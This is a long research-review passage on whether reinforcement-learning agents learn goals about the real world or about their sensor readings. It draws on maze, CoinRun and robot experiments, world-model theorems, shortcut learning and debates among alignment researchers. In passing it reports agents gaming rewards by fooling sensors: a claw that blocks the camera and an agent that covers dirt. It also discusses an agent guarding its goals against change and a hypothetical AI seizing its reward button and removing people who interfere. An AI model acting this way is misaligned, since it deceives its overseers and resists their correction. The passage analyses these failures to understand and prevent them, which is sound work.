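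Goals learned in the first stage of training also persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still favoured blue things and diamonds. If the two training objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned a weaker preference for the new feature than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross learned to value red more and crosses only a little.

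To explain these patterns, Brown and Young model an agent with just ten hidden numbers, w, whereas its network has 4.8 million. They describe an object by a list φ with one entry for each of the four colours and six shapes, set to 1 for the features it has and 0 for the others. The object's value is v = φ·Sw, where S is a table of numbers that they fit once for all agents. The predicted chance that an agent alone with the object will reach it is σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). For each training stage without a worthless object, the method starts from the previous w and changes it in small steps to increase

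σ(v) + τ h(σ(v)),

where v is now the value of that stage's goal. The function h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is largest when the outcome is most uncertain, and it stops v from growing without limit. The steps settle near v = 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so v approaches 1.43 and the predicted chance of reaching the goal is about 81%.

Every step changes w in the direction Sᵀφ. When training raises the value of its goal φ by some amount, it therefore raises the value of another object φ′ by a fraction

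(φ′·SSᵀφ) / (φ·SSᵀφ)

of that amount. For an agent trained on a red cross, the fitted table gives 7.866/12.570 = 0.63 for a blue cross and 3.662/12.570 = 0.29 for a red diamond. The formula also accounts for the effects of a second stage. New training moves w in only one direction, so it leaves much of the earlier learning in place. And an agent that already values red things starts the second stage with some value for a red cross, which leaves less for the cross shape to gain.

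The method correctly predicted the favoured object in 87.71% of pairs when the possible outcomes included the agent reaching neither object, and in 79.03% when Brown and Young removed that third outcome. They computed both figures on agents they had used to fit the table. But when they held out a quarter of the training histories, the prediction error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153. Assigning equal probability to all three outcomes gave an error of 0.368. A version that used only the last stage of training did worse than the full method, at 77.28% and 71.69%. A version that ignored the order of the stages came within a percentage point of the full method.

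These results cover one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. Brown and Young also trained each agent with a single random seed, which is a weakness because the seed mattered so much in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments. They argue that their many related training histories partly make up for it. The method also can't distinguish goals about the world from goals about observations, because it describes a goal as a list of object features and doesn't represent sensor readings separately from the objects that cause them. It would give the same predictions for an agent that wants to reach crosses and for one that wants to see itself reach them.

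### Were the mistaken goals about the world?

Langosco and colleagues sort their cases by what replaced the intended goal: a direction, a location, one of two visible features, or a means to the goal. The cases are harder to sort by whether the mistaken goal concerned the world or the agent's observations, because each can be described both ways.

| Experiment | Mistaken goal as a fact about the world | Mistaken goal as a sensor reading |
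|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | being further to the right | scenery that keeps scrolling past |
| Maze with cheese | being in the top right corner | a mouse drawn in the top right of the image |
| Maze with a yellow line | touching a yellow object | a mouse drawn over pixels with a high red or green value |
| Keys and chests | holding keys | keys drawn in the on-screen inventory |
| Apples and monsters | holding shields | a high number in the input that counts shields |
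| Trees | cutting down trees | trees vanishing from the grid |
| Spheres | moving along with the partner | readings that place the partner close by |
| Coloured shapes | touching a cross | the agent's marker drawn over a cross |

The agent's choices can't show which column is correct, because the games always draw the picture from the state in the same way. The middle column is still the more natural description in most rows. The end of a level is a place, and "go right" is a simple instruction for getting there.

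The permeable wall rules out one goal about observations. A policy that aimed to have the end wall in view would have stopped beside it, but this one ran on. The critic's estimates, however, fit either a preference for images of the wall or a preference for standing next to it.

Colour is the most ambiguous case because it can be treated as a property of the block or as a number in the image's red grid. Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed that their agents depended on such numbers, so their experiment comes closer than the other maze and coin experiments to showing a goal about observations. But an agent that goes to a green line may only have mistaken it for the yellow one, in which case its goal could still be about the object itself.

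Several of these agents also could not have shown a world-directed goal in the test with the card in front of the camera, because they had no memory. The networks of Langosco and colleagues, of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, and of Brown and Young chose each action from the current image alone. If such a network saw someone hang a picture over the lens, at the next step it would see only the picture, and could not keep the belief that the hole was still empty. The agent that followed its partner and the CoinRun agent of Shah and colleagues did have memory, but neither faced a misleading sensor.

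Even a network with memory must learn through training to keep track of what it cannot see. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) measures this with automata, small hidden machines that move from state to state with each input. After training an agent by reward, the experimenters check whether a simple classifier can read the machine's state from the network's internal activity. One test used 103 automata in which no two states ever merge, so an agent that loses track cannot catch up later. The agents failed the check on 86 of them, even though their networks were able to represent the state. However, agents rarely earned high reward without knowing the state, so a policy that succeeds at such a task has probably learned to track it. The policy would need the same knowledge to predict its own future observations.

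### Displays and sensors

One result from the keys-and-chests game comes closer to a goal about a display. The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent is holding. Langosco and colleagues report that the agent was occasionally distracted by these pictures and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them. Although its reward came from the game's true state, the agent was pursuing something that existed only on the screen.

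The agent may have wanted keys and mistaken the pictures for real ones, or it may have learned to approach anything that looks like a key, without distinguishing keys from pictures of them. It probably did not want the display to be full, because that goal would have given it a reason to avoid chests, which use up keys, and no reason to walk towards the display. Langosco and colleagues do not say how often the agent walked towards the display, and they did not vary the display to test which description was right.

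The evidence that networks rely on displays is stronger for networks trained to predict something than for networks trained to act. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examines networks trained to predict reward from the screens of Atari games. In the submarine game Seaquest, the network relied most on the on-screen score, and its predictions became quite noisy when the experimenters removed the score. In Breakout, which also displays a score, the network relied on the ball instead, and removing the score changed nothing. Training therefore sometimes produces a network that relies on a display that matches the reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes a similar error in networks that learn to drive by copying a person. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, and the network may learn to brake in response to the light. Neither paper's networks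 were policies trained on reward, so neither paper shows a policy with the goal of making a display read a certain way.

Agents can learn to deceive sensors when doing so raises their reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts the case of a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp an object. People judged its attempts from a single camera angle, and it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent trained on a sensor-based score learned to cover dirt. It scored 23 on the sensor and 0 on the true measure. A second agent, trained with a constraint, reached the same sensor score without covering anything and scored 2 out of a possible 4 on the true measure. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation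 in RL* (2026) builds comparable faults into simulated walking robots, such as a bonus that appears when a hard impact at speed overloads a motion sensor. In all three cases the reward came from the faulty judgement or measurement, so none of these agents learned to deceive a sensor under a true-state reward.

*MONA* (2025) includes a game much like the running example. An agent on a grid has two blocks and a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a block going in. Each block in the hole earns 1 and each step costs 0.01. If the agent first pushes one block in front of the camera, it can keep the episode going and collect the reward more than once. The reward for each block depends on where the block really is, but the camera affects how long the agent can keep earning. A true-state reward therefore protects against tampering only if the sensors don't influence the total in some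 other way. In the basic version, the experimenters computed the best action for every state instead of training a network on images, so the game shows which behaviour such a reward favours but not what a network would learn to want.

The shortage of clear cases of goals about observations under true-state rewards is only weak evidence that such goals are rare. Experimenters can discover a substitute goal only if they separate it from the intended one, and in these games they moved the coins, the cheese and the keys but didn't change how the game's state determined the image. The known failures also don't show how often agents learn wrong goals about objects and places, since Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to fail.

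The end of the level could replace the coin as the agent's goal because it was present at every reward and seems to have been easier to learn. An image of a filled hole would also be present every time the block-pushing robot was rewarded, but none of these experiments tested whether a goal about such an image is easier to learn than a goal about the block.

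## What favours goals about the world?

Without such a test, the case for goals about the world rests mainly on arguments about how agents learn: what they must know to succeed, which of their concepts the reward strengthens, and which events they come to value.

### Competent agents represent the state

An agent can aim for a hole to be filled only if something in its network distinguishes filled holes from empty ones. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of how its actions change the world.

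The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent sees the current state exactly and receives a goal as an input, and the same goal and history always lead it to the same action. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach state A, take action b there, and be in state C at the next moment", or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

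Under these conditions, an experimenter who sees only which actions the agent chooses for different goals can work out the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a push that succeeds 90% of the time, this is 0.045 when n is 101 and δ is 0.1. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals P just as accurately if it can achieve that rate on goals of about 900 steps.

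The method amounts to offering the agent bets. Suppose the robot has to push the block 20 times, taking it back out after each success. Its goal is to have at most k successes if it starts by raising its arm, and more than k if it starts by lowering its arm. When k is 17, the chance of more than 17 successes is 0.68, so a perfectly competent robot lowers its arm. When k is 18, the chance of at most 18 successes is 0.61, so it raises its arm. The experimenter can conclude from these choices that the success rate is close to 18 in 20, without watching any pushes.

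Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more data could handle longer goals, and the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

The theorem does not apply directly to the block-pushing robot, because it requires competence at many goals and the robot has learned only one. A policy can be excellent at filling one hole without containing enough information to predict what other pushes would do. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is competent only at goals it must meet with its very next action, one cannot infer the probabilities of its actions' outcomes from its choices.

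The robot also sees images instead of states. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that receive only observations and may act at random, provided δ is below ½. The extended theorem covers even a world in which every observation is identical, because the goals are still about true states. An agent that bets well on hidden outcomes must know the odds, though it may never find out whether it won. The proof also gives the agent unlimited time, so it eventually reaches every state by moving at random. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking longer might make the result false, and the robot is penalised 0.01 for every step.

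If the goals were about observations instead, an agent in the world of identical observations could be optimal without knowing anything about the states. The theorem assumes that agents have goals about the world, so it doesn't show that competent agents have them. Richens and colleagues describe their result as completing a set of three. Planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy, inverse reinforcement learning uses a world model and a policy to infer a goal, and their method uses a policy and a goal to recover a world model. Because their method needs the goal as an input, it can't be used to discover an unknown goal.

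Suppose the robot's camera shows a filled hole after 1% of failed pushes. An experimenter would infer a success rate of 0.9 from a robot betting on blocks and 0.901 from one betting on images, and would need extremely long goals to tell the two apart.

We can also look inside a network to see which parts of the state it represents. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* (2026) does this with TurboSens, a simulated jet engine whose hidden state has two parts. Wear builds up slowly. Fouling, a layer of dust and deposits, masks the wear until the agent's own maintenance removes the layer. The agent receives noisy sensor readings under several operating conditions, and part of its network, the encoder, condenses them into an internal summary. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains some encoders through reward. JEPA trains others without reward to predict their own summaries of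 missing parts of the data. The simulator stores the true wear and fouling, so the researchers could check how well each summary recovered them.

The encoder trained by reward tracked the fouling, because the policy had to react to it, and discarded the wear. The encoder trained by prediction recovered the wear better but did not track the fouling. The researchers then trained an encoder by prediction, froze it, and trained a policy on top of it by reward. This combination performed as well as reward training alone on the default task and recovered the wear better.

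So reward can teach a network about the hidden state, but perhaps only about the parts that matter for its actions. The block-pushing robot would probably learn to track the block. But it might never learn to track whether a picture covers the lens, because that makes no difference to the reward unless pictures appear in training.

An agent with a complete representation of the state could still have goals about either the world or its observations, since it can use that representation to predict images as well as outcomes. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for any particular purpose, such as planning. A defender of the argument can reply that a network that already tracks the block needs only a small further change to have a goal about it, while a goal about the image requires the network to work out how the block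 will look. Whether training makes that small change depends on how reward affects a network that already has such concepts.

### Reward strengthens the concepts behind an action

Alex Turner's essay *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes how simple training might produce an AI that wants diamonds. Turner chose diamonds because they are easier to specify than human values, and he presents the story as plausible but with invented details. Since diamonds are objects in the world, the story also describes how an AI could develop a goal about the world.

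Training starts without any reward. A large network learns to predict many kinds of data, including extra data about diamonds. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. By this point the network can move around and should have a concept of a diamond much like a person's.

Next, the trainers reward the robot for approaching a diamond. Many changes to the network would make the robot do this more often. Turner expects the updates to favour simple rules built from concepts the network already has, such as "if a diamond is nearby, approach it".

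A rule such as "approach shiny things" would earn the same reward, so the trainers replace the diamond with decoys (a sapphire, five chairs, or a shiny white object) and penalize the robot for approaching them. They can also look inside the network and choose decoys so that only its diamond concept separates the rewarded approaches from the penalized ones. Turner imagines 50 to 1,000 such trials, early enough that the agent doesn't yet know it is being trained and so can't behave well merely to protect some other goal.

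The tasks then get harder, from walking to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and solving mazes, but each ends with a diamond and a reward. The agent's new skills develop around the motive it already has. Since its diamond concept already leads to reward, the updates are unlikely to replace that concept with an unfamiliar one. Once the agent understands its own training, it tries to keep its motive, because it predicts that losing it would lead to fewer diamonds.

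Brown and Young's maze experiments offer some support for the last part of this explanation, since the preferences their agents learned in the first stage of training survived the second. But one commenter on Turner's essay doubts that early learning matters as much in very large networks. Each update changes a large network only slightly, and it may strengthen every rule that fits the data instead of building on whichever rule succeeded first. Brown and Young used too small a network to settle this.

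Turner also explains why the agent wouldn't fool its own diamond concept. Someone who wants to spend time with friends could look for a way to make their future self feel as if this were happening. But they can predict that they would end up daydreaming alone, and they reject the plan because they want company now. In the same way, a robot that judges plans by whether the block will be in the hole would reject a plan that only produces a picture of it there. A robot that judged plans by the image would use the same foresight to choose the picture. Turner's argument therefore explains how an agent with a world-directed goal would behave, but not why training would give it that goal.

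Turner expects the agent to end up with several motives. The essay calls them *shards*, meaning influences on the agent's decisions that become active in particular situations. The main ones are for acquiring, producing, being near and *seeing* diamonds, with weaker ones for reward and human approval. So even this story, which favours goals about the world, includes a motive about observations. A robot trained in a similar way might want both a filled hole and the sight of one, and what it did with the card in front of its camera would depend on which motive was stronger.

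#### Soares's objections

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Turner in 2022 that this training would produce either an unintelligent robot that moves towards diamonds or an intelligent one that wants other things. He argued that an agent that only walks to diamonds never learns to think, and that if the trainers add tasks that require thought, the rewards also strengthen goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answered that the chess games and mazes do require thought and still end with a diamond, but agreed that the agent would also acquire other goals.

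Soares also expected the agent to pick up goals related to diamonds, such as wanting glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or closeness to diamonds rather than their existence. Turner asked why these goals would replace the goal of having diamonds instead of forming alongside it. But Turner agreed that the goal of having diamonds might not form properly, and called this one of the main ways the story could fail.

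Soares's most serious objection is that a strong diamond motive in training might not survive the agent's reflection on conflicts between its motives. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slight unease about it, but we can't infer that the enjoyment will win once they think it over. Turner replied that an agent that chooses plans mainly by how many diamonds they lead to would reject any plan to adopt a different goal, because that plan would lead to fewer diamonds.

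That reply gives a reason why a dominant motive might last, but it applies equally to any motive. An agent that mainly wanted to *see* diamonds would reject plans that led it to see fewer of them. Whether the agent ends up with a goal about the world therefore depends on which motive the early rewards strengthen most, which depends on what the rewards track.

### When the agent learns how the labels are made

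In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the rewards in the story depend on people, who will sometimes misjudge whether the robot has approached a diamond. An agent that learned to predict their decisions, including the mistakes, would earn more reward than one that just approached diamonds. Training would therefore strengthen the agent's concept of the labelling process over its concept of a diamond.

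Quintin Pope, another researcher, replied that inferring a hidden process from its effects is very hard for a learning system. People don't usually end up pursuing activity in their brain's reward circuits, which they discovered only through neuroscience. Wentworth answered that the agent only needs to learn a simple pattern in the process's mistakes, such as a tendency to reward anything that looks right on camera.

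Turner expected mistakes in rewarding the agent to do limited damage, because the agent begins with a concept of diamonds but no concept of the labelling process. Turner's examples were a trainer who rewards 99% of approaches to cut gems but only 90% of approaches to uncut ones, and a trainer who is grumpy and gives too few rewards for the first five minutes. Wentworth pointed out that both examples involve missing rewards, whereas the dangerous mistake is to reward the agent for approaching a convincing fake. "Things that look like diamonds" is probably as natural a concept as "diamonds", and every rewarded fake strengthens the first concept at the expense of the second. Turner thought the agent would then value both, and that the many other rewards in its training, such as those for collecting diamonds in video games, would do little to strengthen the concept of a lookalike.

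Turner and Wentworth disagree partly about how quickly the damage grows with the number of mistaken rewards. Suppose that in 20 of 1,000 attempts a picture makes an empty hole look filled, and a judge who relies on the camera rewards all 20. The concept "looks filled" then fits the reward in all 1,000 attempts, while "is filled" fits it in 980. Turner thinks the damage would be roughly proportional to the error rate, here 2%. Wentworth suggested that a concept's influence grows exponentially with the number of cases it gets right. If each extra correct case doubled that influence, 20 of them would make "looks filled" about a million times as influential as "is filled". Wentworth later said that the objection doesn't depend on exponential growth.

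When the reward comes from the simulator's state, these 20 attempts instead favour the goal about the hole itself. None of the fakes earns a reward, so "is filled" fits all 1,000 cases and "looks filled" fits 980. The faster such differences add up, the more a true-state reward favours the goal about the hole. With an exact reward, Wentworth's objection therefore becomes an argument for world-directed goals, but only if the agent encounters such fakes in the simulator.

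Part of the objection still holds, because a formula is also a labelling process. Suppose the formula counts the block as in the hole whenever the block's centre is within 1 cm of the hole's centre. A block wedged at an angle across the rim might then earn full reward, so "within 1 cm" would fit the rewards better than "in the hole". The agent could learn the goal of getting the block within 1 cm, which is slightly wrong but still about the world. It could also learn the more general goal of making the program return a 1, which is reward-directed. Neither goal would make the agent care about the camera image.

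Wentworth also objected that rewarding an agent for approaching diamonds may teach it to want to be near them, and perhaps even to dislike diamonds that are far away. Wentworth recommended rewarding it for the total amount of diamond in its environment. This is hard to measure in the real world, but a simulator can calculate it exactly.

But another commenter worried that an agent trained mainly in simulation might value simulated diamonds instead of real ones. A robot can't act on such a preference if it can't tell a simulated table from a real one. If it can tell them apart, then "the block is in the hole" and "the simulated block is in the simulated hole" are different goals, and both fit every reward it has received.

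### Agents value the event before the reward

Steven Byrnes, who studies the alignment of AI systems with brain-like learning, gives another reason to expect goals about the world. He says that agents of a certain kind come to want noticeable real events that have reliably happened just before reward, rather than the reward signal itself, at least at first.

The argument concerns agents that plan. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes describes an agent that imagines the results of a plan and judges them with a learned *value function*, which estimates how good each situation is. The reward function corrects the value function only after the agent has carried out the plan.

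A standard rule for making the correction is called temporal difference learning. After the agent moves from situation x to situation x′ and receives reward r, it changes the value V of x as follows:

V(x) ← V(x) + α[r + γV(x′) − V(x)].

Each correction moves the value of x towards the reward that followed plus the value of the next situation, discounted by γ, and α sets the size of the correction.

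Suppose a person reaches for a button and then presses it, which gives the agent a reward of 1. Let the learning rate α be 0.5 and the discount factor γ be 1, with every value starting at 0. After one, two and three presses, the value of seeing the button pressed is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The value of seeing the person reach for it is 0, 0.25 and 0.5, because it can rise only after the press has gained some value. The event immediately before the reward becomes valuable first, and earlier events become valuable because they lead to it.

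Byrnes's essay *Reward button alignment* (2025) works through such a case, in which programmers connect the reward function to a physical button on a wall. Byrnes expects that after a few presses, a brain-like AI will want people to press the button, and the programmers can then offer presses in exchange for work. They might give it $100,000 to invest and promise to press the button if they can later withdraw $1 billion, after a year of checking for illegal or underhanded behaviour.

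Byrnes thinks this is a terrible plan for a powerful AI, which would have reason to seize the button and remove anyone who might interfere. But the case shows what has to be true for an agent to learn a goal about a particular event. The AI must experience some presses, because just hearing about the button won't change its value function. It must be able to see them, perhaps on a video feed. It should already understand the world well, and it should have no other strong source of reward.

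If the programmers hide the reward button, the AI no longer sees a button press that it could value. Byrnes considers an AI that sends an email. The programmers then pause the AI, read the email and reward it before letting it continue. To the AI, the reward seems to come directly from sending a good email, much as swallowing food feels satisfying to a hungry person.

Training in a simulator with a true-state reward resembles the hidden-button case. The robot sees no button, judge or score, so the most noticeable event before the reward is probably the block dropping into the hole. By Byrnes's reasoning, the robot should come to value that event.

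However, the image of the block dropping in predicts reward just as well as the event itself. The learning rule responds to what comes before a reward, whether or not it caused the reward. Byrnes's conditions include a video feed because the AI can value the press only through some input that represents it. Whether the AI comes to value the press or the picture of it depends on how its world model interprets that input.

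Further experience can separate the two if the agent keeps learning. Suppose it first values a recording of a press as highly as a real press, at 0.875. No reward follows the recording, so its value falls to about 0.22 after two viewings, while real presses keep their value. In a discussion of this case, Byrnes said the agent would conclude that the recording was "not the real thing". Under a true-state reward, a picture of a filled hole would lose value in the same way if the agent tries it during training and can tell it from the real hole.

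#### Would a smarter agent look past the event?

In the same discussion, a reader objected that the agent's goal would change as it became more intelligent. A very simple agent would enjoy videos of the button. A somewhat smarter one would care about the real button. An even smarter one would realize that a wire runs from the button to its own reward circuit and care about that instead. The reader doubted that anyone could make an agent stop at exactly the right point.

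Byrnes replied that knowing about the wire isn't enough to make the agent want to use it, and that this would be true even if the agent had a drawer full of similar buttons and connected them to wires all the time. When the agent considers breaking open the wall, it judges the plan with its current value function, which rates pressing the button highly and has never associated the bare wire with a reward. Judged this way, the plan would destroy something valuable and also change the agent so that it stopped caring. People can likewise understand how an addictive drug works without wanting to take it.

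But Byrnes accepts that if the agent ever connects the wire, the reward will update its value function and it will want to do so again. So the goal is stable only as long as the agent doesn't try it. Byrnes also says it is hard to predict what value a learned value function will assign to plans unlike any the agent has tried. One commenter on the essay suggested that an agent trained with a button might end up seeking the mental state that a press causes, or an exaggerated version of it that no real press could produce. Byrnes answered that an agent that pursued something merely similar, such as other red buttons, would get no reward and would learn its mistake. A frozen policy could not learn from the missing reward.

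Even if the reader's objection is right, it doesn't predict a goal about camera images when the reward depends on the true state. With a camera-based reward, the chain of causes is

push → block in hole → camera image → reward.

An agent whose attention moved closer to the reward would pass from the block to the image. With a true-state reward, the chain is

push → block in hole → reward,

and the image is a separate effect of the block's position. An agent looking for what lies closer to the reward would pass from the block to the program that reads its coordinates. It could become reward-directed, but it would have no reason to stop at the image on the way. It also couldn't experiment with that program during training.

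This advantage of true-state rewards depends on the agent being able to distinguish what causes its reward from what merely accompanies it. Byrnes wants the AI to understand the world before the first press, and Turner's network learns about diamonds before its first reward. The jet-engine study found that learning about the world first can also preserve knowledge about the hidden state that reward training alone would discard. A robot policy that starts from random weights has no such understanding. It learns both what a block is and what to do with it from the same rewards, which at first can only strengthen responses to pixels.

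## What favours goals about observations?

A network that starts from random weights can respond to the colour of a few pixels long before it can locate a block. Two arguments for expecting goals about observations build on this. The first is that a test on the image is simpler than a test on the state, and training favours simple solutions. The second is that networks learn easy features first, and training then puts little pressure on them to replace those features.

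### What each test costs

Suppose the camera never moves, the hole always covers the same 25 pixels, the block is red and the table is grey. A network can detect a filled hole in the image by multiplying each pixel's red value by a weight, adding up the results and comparing the sum with a threshold. This takes 26 numbers, 25 for the weights and one for the threshold. To determine whether the block is really in the hole, the network needs the same 26 numbers, because the image is its main evidence. It also needs a way to detect that something has covered the lens, a memory of that event, and a rule for ignoring the image afterwards. With one fixed camera, the image test is part of the state test, so it has to be simpler.

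How much this matters depends on how often the two tests disagree. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were compressing its training data. In their model, the learner chooses the predictor p with the smallest total

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the predictor, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that the predictor's errors cost. A simple predictor wins when N is small. A more accurate one takes over once its savings have paid for its greater length.

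Suppose the state test takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the image test, and 1% of the images that show a filled hole are fakes. If the image test assigns a 99% chance of reward to each of these images, encoding the actual rewards takes an average of 0.081 extra bits per image. A perfect state test needs no extra bits, so its total description becomes shorter after about 1,000/0.081 ≈ 12,400 of these images. If 10% were fakes, this would happen after about 2,100. With no fakes, the image test makes no errors either, and its total description stays shorter however long training lasts.

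Marty and colleagues tested their model on handwritten digits. Networks had to classify each digit as smaller or greater than 5, and the digit's colour was an easier but less reliable clue than its shape. The networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on more. Across all the variations the team tried, the predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976. These networks learned from labelled images, so applying the model to a policy trained by reward is an extrapolation.

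The comparison reverses when a filled hole can look many different ways. If the simulator puts the camera in one of 100 positions, a list of appearances needs a separate patch of pixels for each position, or 2,600 numbers in total. A network that works out where the block and the hole are on the table can use a single rule for every view, such as "less than 1 cm apart". Locating them takes parameters too, but the policy has to do that anyway to push the block. Hidden objects also favour goals about the state. When the arm passes between the camera and a filled hole, the image shows only the arm while the reward stays at 1. A network with a stored belief about where the block is can still get this case right, which no test on the current image can do.

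The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* gives a small example of one hidden object that explains several readings. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, and a glider is a pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Two sensors lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. If a glider passes over the first, the second gives the same readings 100 steps later. Someone who thinks of the glider needs to remember one object instead of a list of coincidences between the two sensors' readings.

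Varied views therefore work against goals about particular pixels, but a goal about what the images depict can survive them. A network that computes the block's position from images could aim for images that depict a filled hole from any angle. This goal uses the same geometry as the goal about the block and leaves out only the check that the images are genuine, so it is still slightly simpler. Extra cameras would help most if a picture sometimes covered one of them while the others still showed an empty hole, because the network would then have to choose between conflicting images.

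More training in the same simulator can also do harm. Marty and colleagues predict that a learner with enough data will abandon a sound feature for more complicated ones that predict better in the training environments but fail elsewhere. Some of their digit images carried watermarks whose meaning the networks had to memorize, and with enough examples the networks switched from relying on shape to relying on watermarks. For the robot, the best possible predictor in the simulator is the history reward, which uses every regularity of the simulated camera, including those that real cameras lack.

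### Why the easy feature stays

Marty and colleagues measure a predictor's length by how quickly a network learns it, so the predictors they count as simpler are also the ones networks learn first. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of *shortcut learning*, in which a network relies on a feature that happens to work in training instead of the one its designers intended.

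A network can learn to rely on a shortcut that isn't the better predictor. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is to the network. According to *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), when two features predict the label equally well, a network mainly represents the one that was easier to decode before training. Sometimes it represents the easier feature more strongly even when the harder one is more reliable.

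For a linear model, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a simple condition. Let the intended feature have strength β_c in the input and always agree with the label. Let the shortcut have strength β_s and agree with the label in a fraction α of the examples. The shortcut wins when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

If the camera is always right, α is 1 and the feature with the stronger signal is learned first. If the camera misleads 1% of the time, the factor 2α − 1 is 0.98, and the image is still learned first if its signal is just over 2% stronger than the alternative. Rare fakes therefore hardly affect which feature comes first. The choice of training algorithm can matter more. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a misleading pixel to images of digits. The Muon algorithm, which learns features more evenly than ordinary gradient descent, did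 worse than gradient descent when the pixel was faint and better when it was bright.

*Gradient starvation* explains why the slower feature may never catch up. A standard way to train a classifier is to reduce log(1 + e^(−m)) on each example, where m is positive if the answer is correct and grows with the network's confidence in the correct answer. The strength of each example's update is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at the start, when m is 0. Once an easy feature has raised m to 5, this factor is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller, so the example contributes much less to learning its other features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that the effect occurs in a simplified network with two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked.

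*Gradient Starvation* also reports an experiment in which a network had to tell low digits from high ones in coloured images. The researchers mislabelled a quarter of the images, so shape could predict only 75% of the labels. Colour matched 80% of the labels in one part of the training data and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. With ordinary training, the network scored 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test, much worse than guessing. A network trained on grey images scored 73.0% on the test. When the researchers penalized large outputs, which keeps one feature from reducing the error so much that the network stops learning others, a network trained on coloured digits scored 68.4%. This network still learned the colours and followed them when an image contained nothing else, but its predictions from colour were less confident, so shape could outweigh colour.

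The same paper describes a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no mistakes on the book, so it has no errors from which to learn chess. If the simulated camera is always accurate, an AI could likewise learn to seek the image of a filled hole, and it would then have no errors from which to learn to seek the filled hole itself.

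Later training may add the intended feature without removing the shortcut. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) train a small network on examples whose label depends on whether two inputs differ. Neither input predicts the label alone. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. If λ is small enough, the network learns the shortcut first, and this suppresses the other two inputs. After enough training to have learned the real rule if there were no shortcut, the network is right on almost every example where the shortcut matches the label and wrong on almost all the others. LaBonte and Muthukumar also have preliminary evidence that if λ stays at a fixed value such as 0.1, the network eventually learns the real rule in separate neurons and keeps the shortcut in the others.

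Reinforcement learning uses a different update, but that update weakens in a similar way. Once the robot fills the hole reliably and nothing it tries does better than predicted, the updates average to zero. The policy can then keep whatever goal it had when it became competent, much as early preferences persisted in Brown and Young's mazes.

However, a coloured digit offers colour and shape as separate clues, whereas even a world-directed policy has to rely on the image for information about the block. Training could still fail to teach the policy to correct for misleading images, for example by remembering that a card is hanging in front of the lens. Shortcut experiments therefore give good reason to expect that a policy which succeeds without this correction will not learn it, but much weaker reason to expect that the policy will value images for their own sake.

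### Do larger or pretrained networks resist shortcuts?

A large dataset doesn't remove shortcuts if it keeps the same coincidences. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on a collection of more than a million robot demonstrations. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

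The team then fine-tuned a pretrained policy on a real robot arm with two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint. When they combined one task's instruction with the other's viewpoint, the policy succeeded 20% of the time and often did the task originally filmed from that viewpoint. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success to 75% and eliminated this reliance on viewpoint. But when the team increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten in a simulation with another policy, tying each viewpoint to a single task, success with unfamiliar combinations fell to zero.

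Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, ran similar tests on policies built from different pretrained vision-language models. Neither size nor general ability predicted which policies would resist the shortcut. One of the smaller policies showed no sign of it, while a policy built on the model with the best average benchmark scores often followed the viewpoint and rarely succeeded. In the three networks they examined layer by layer, the viewpoint influenced the early layers, but only the resistant network's later layers used the instruction to correct the error.

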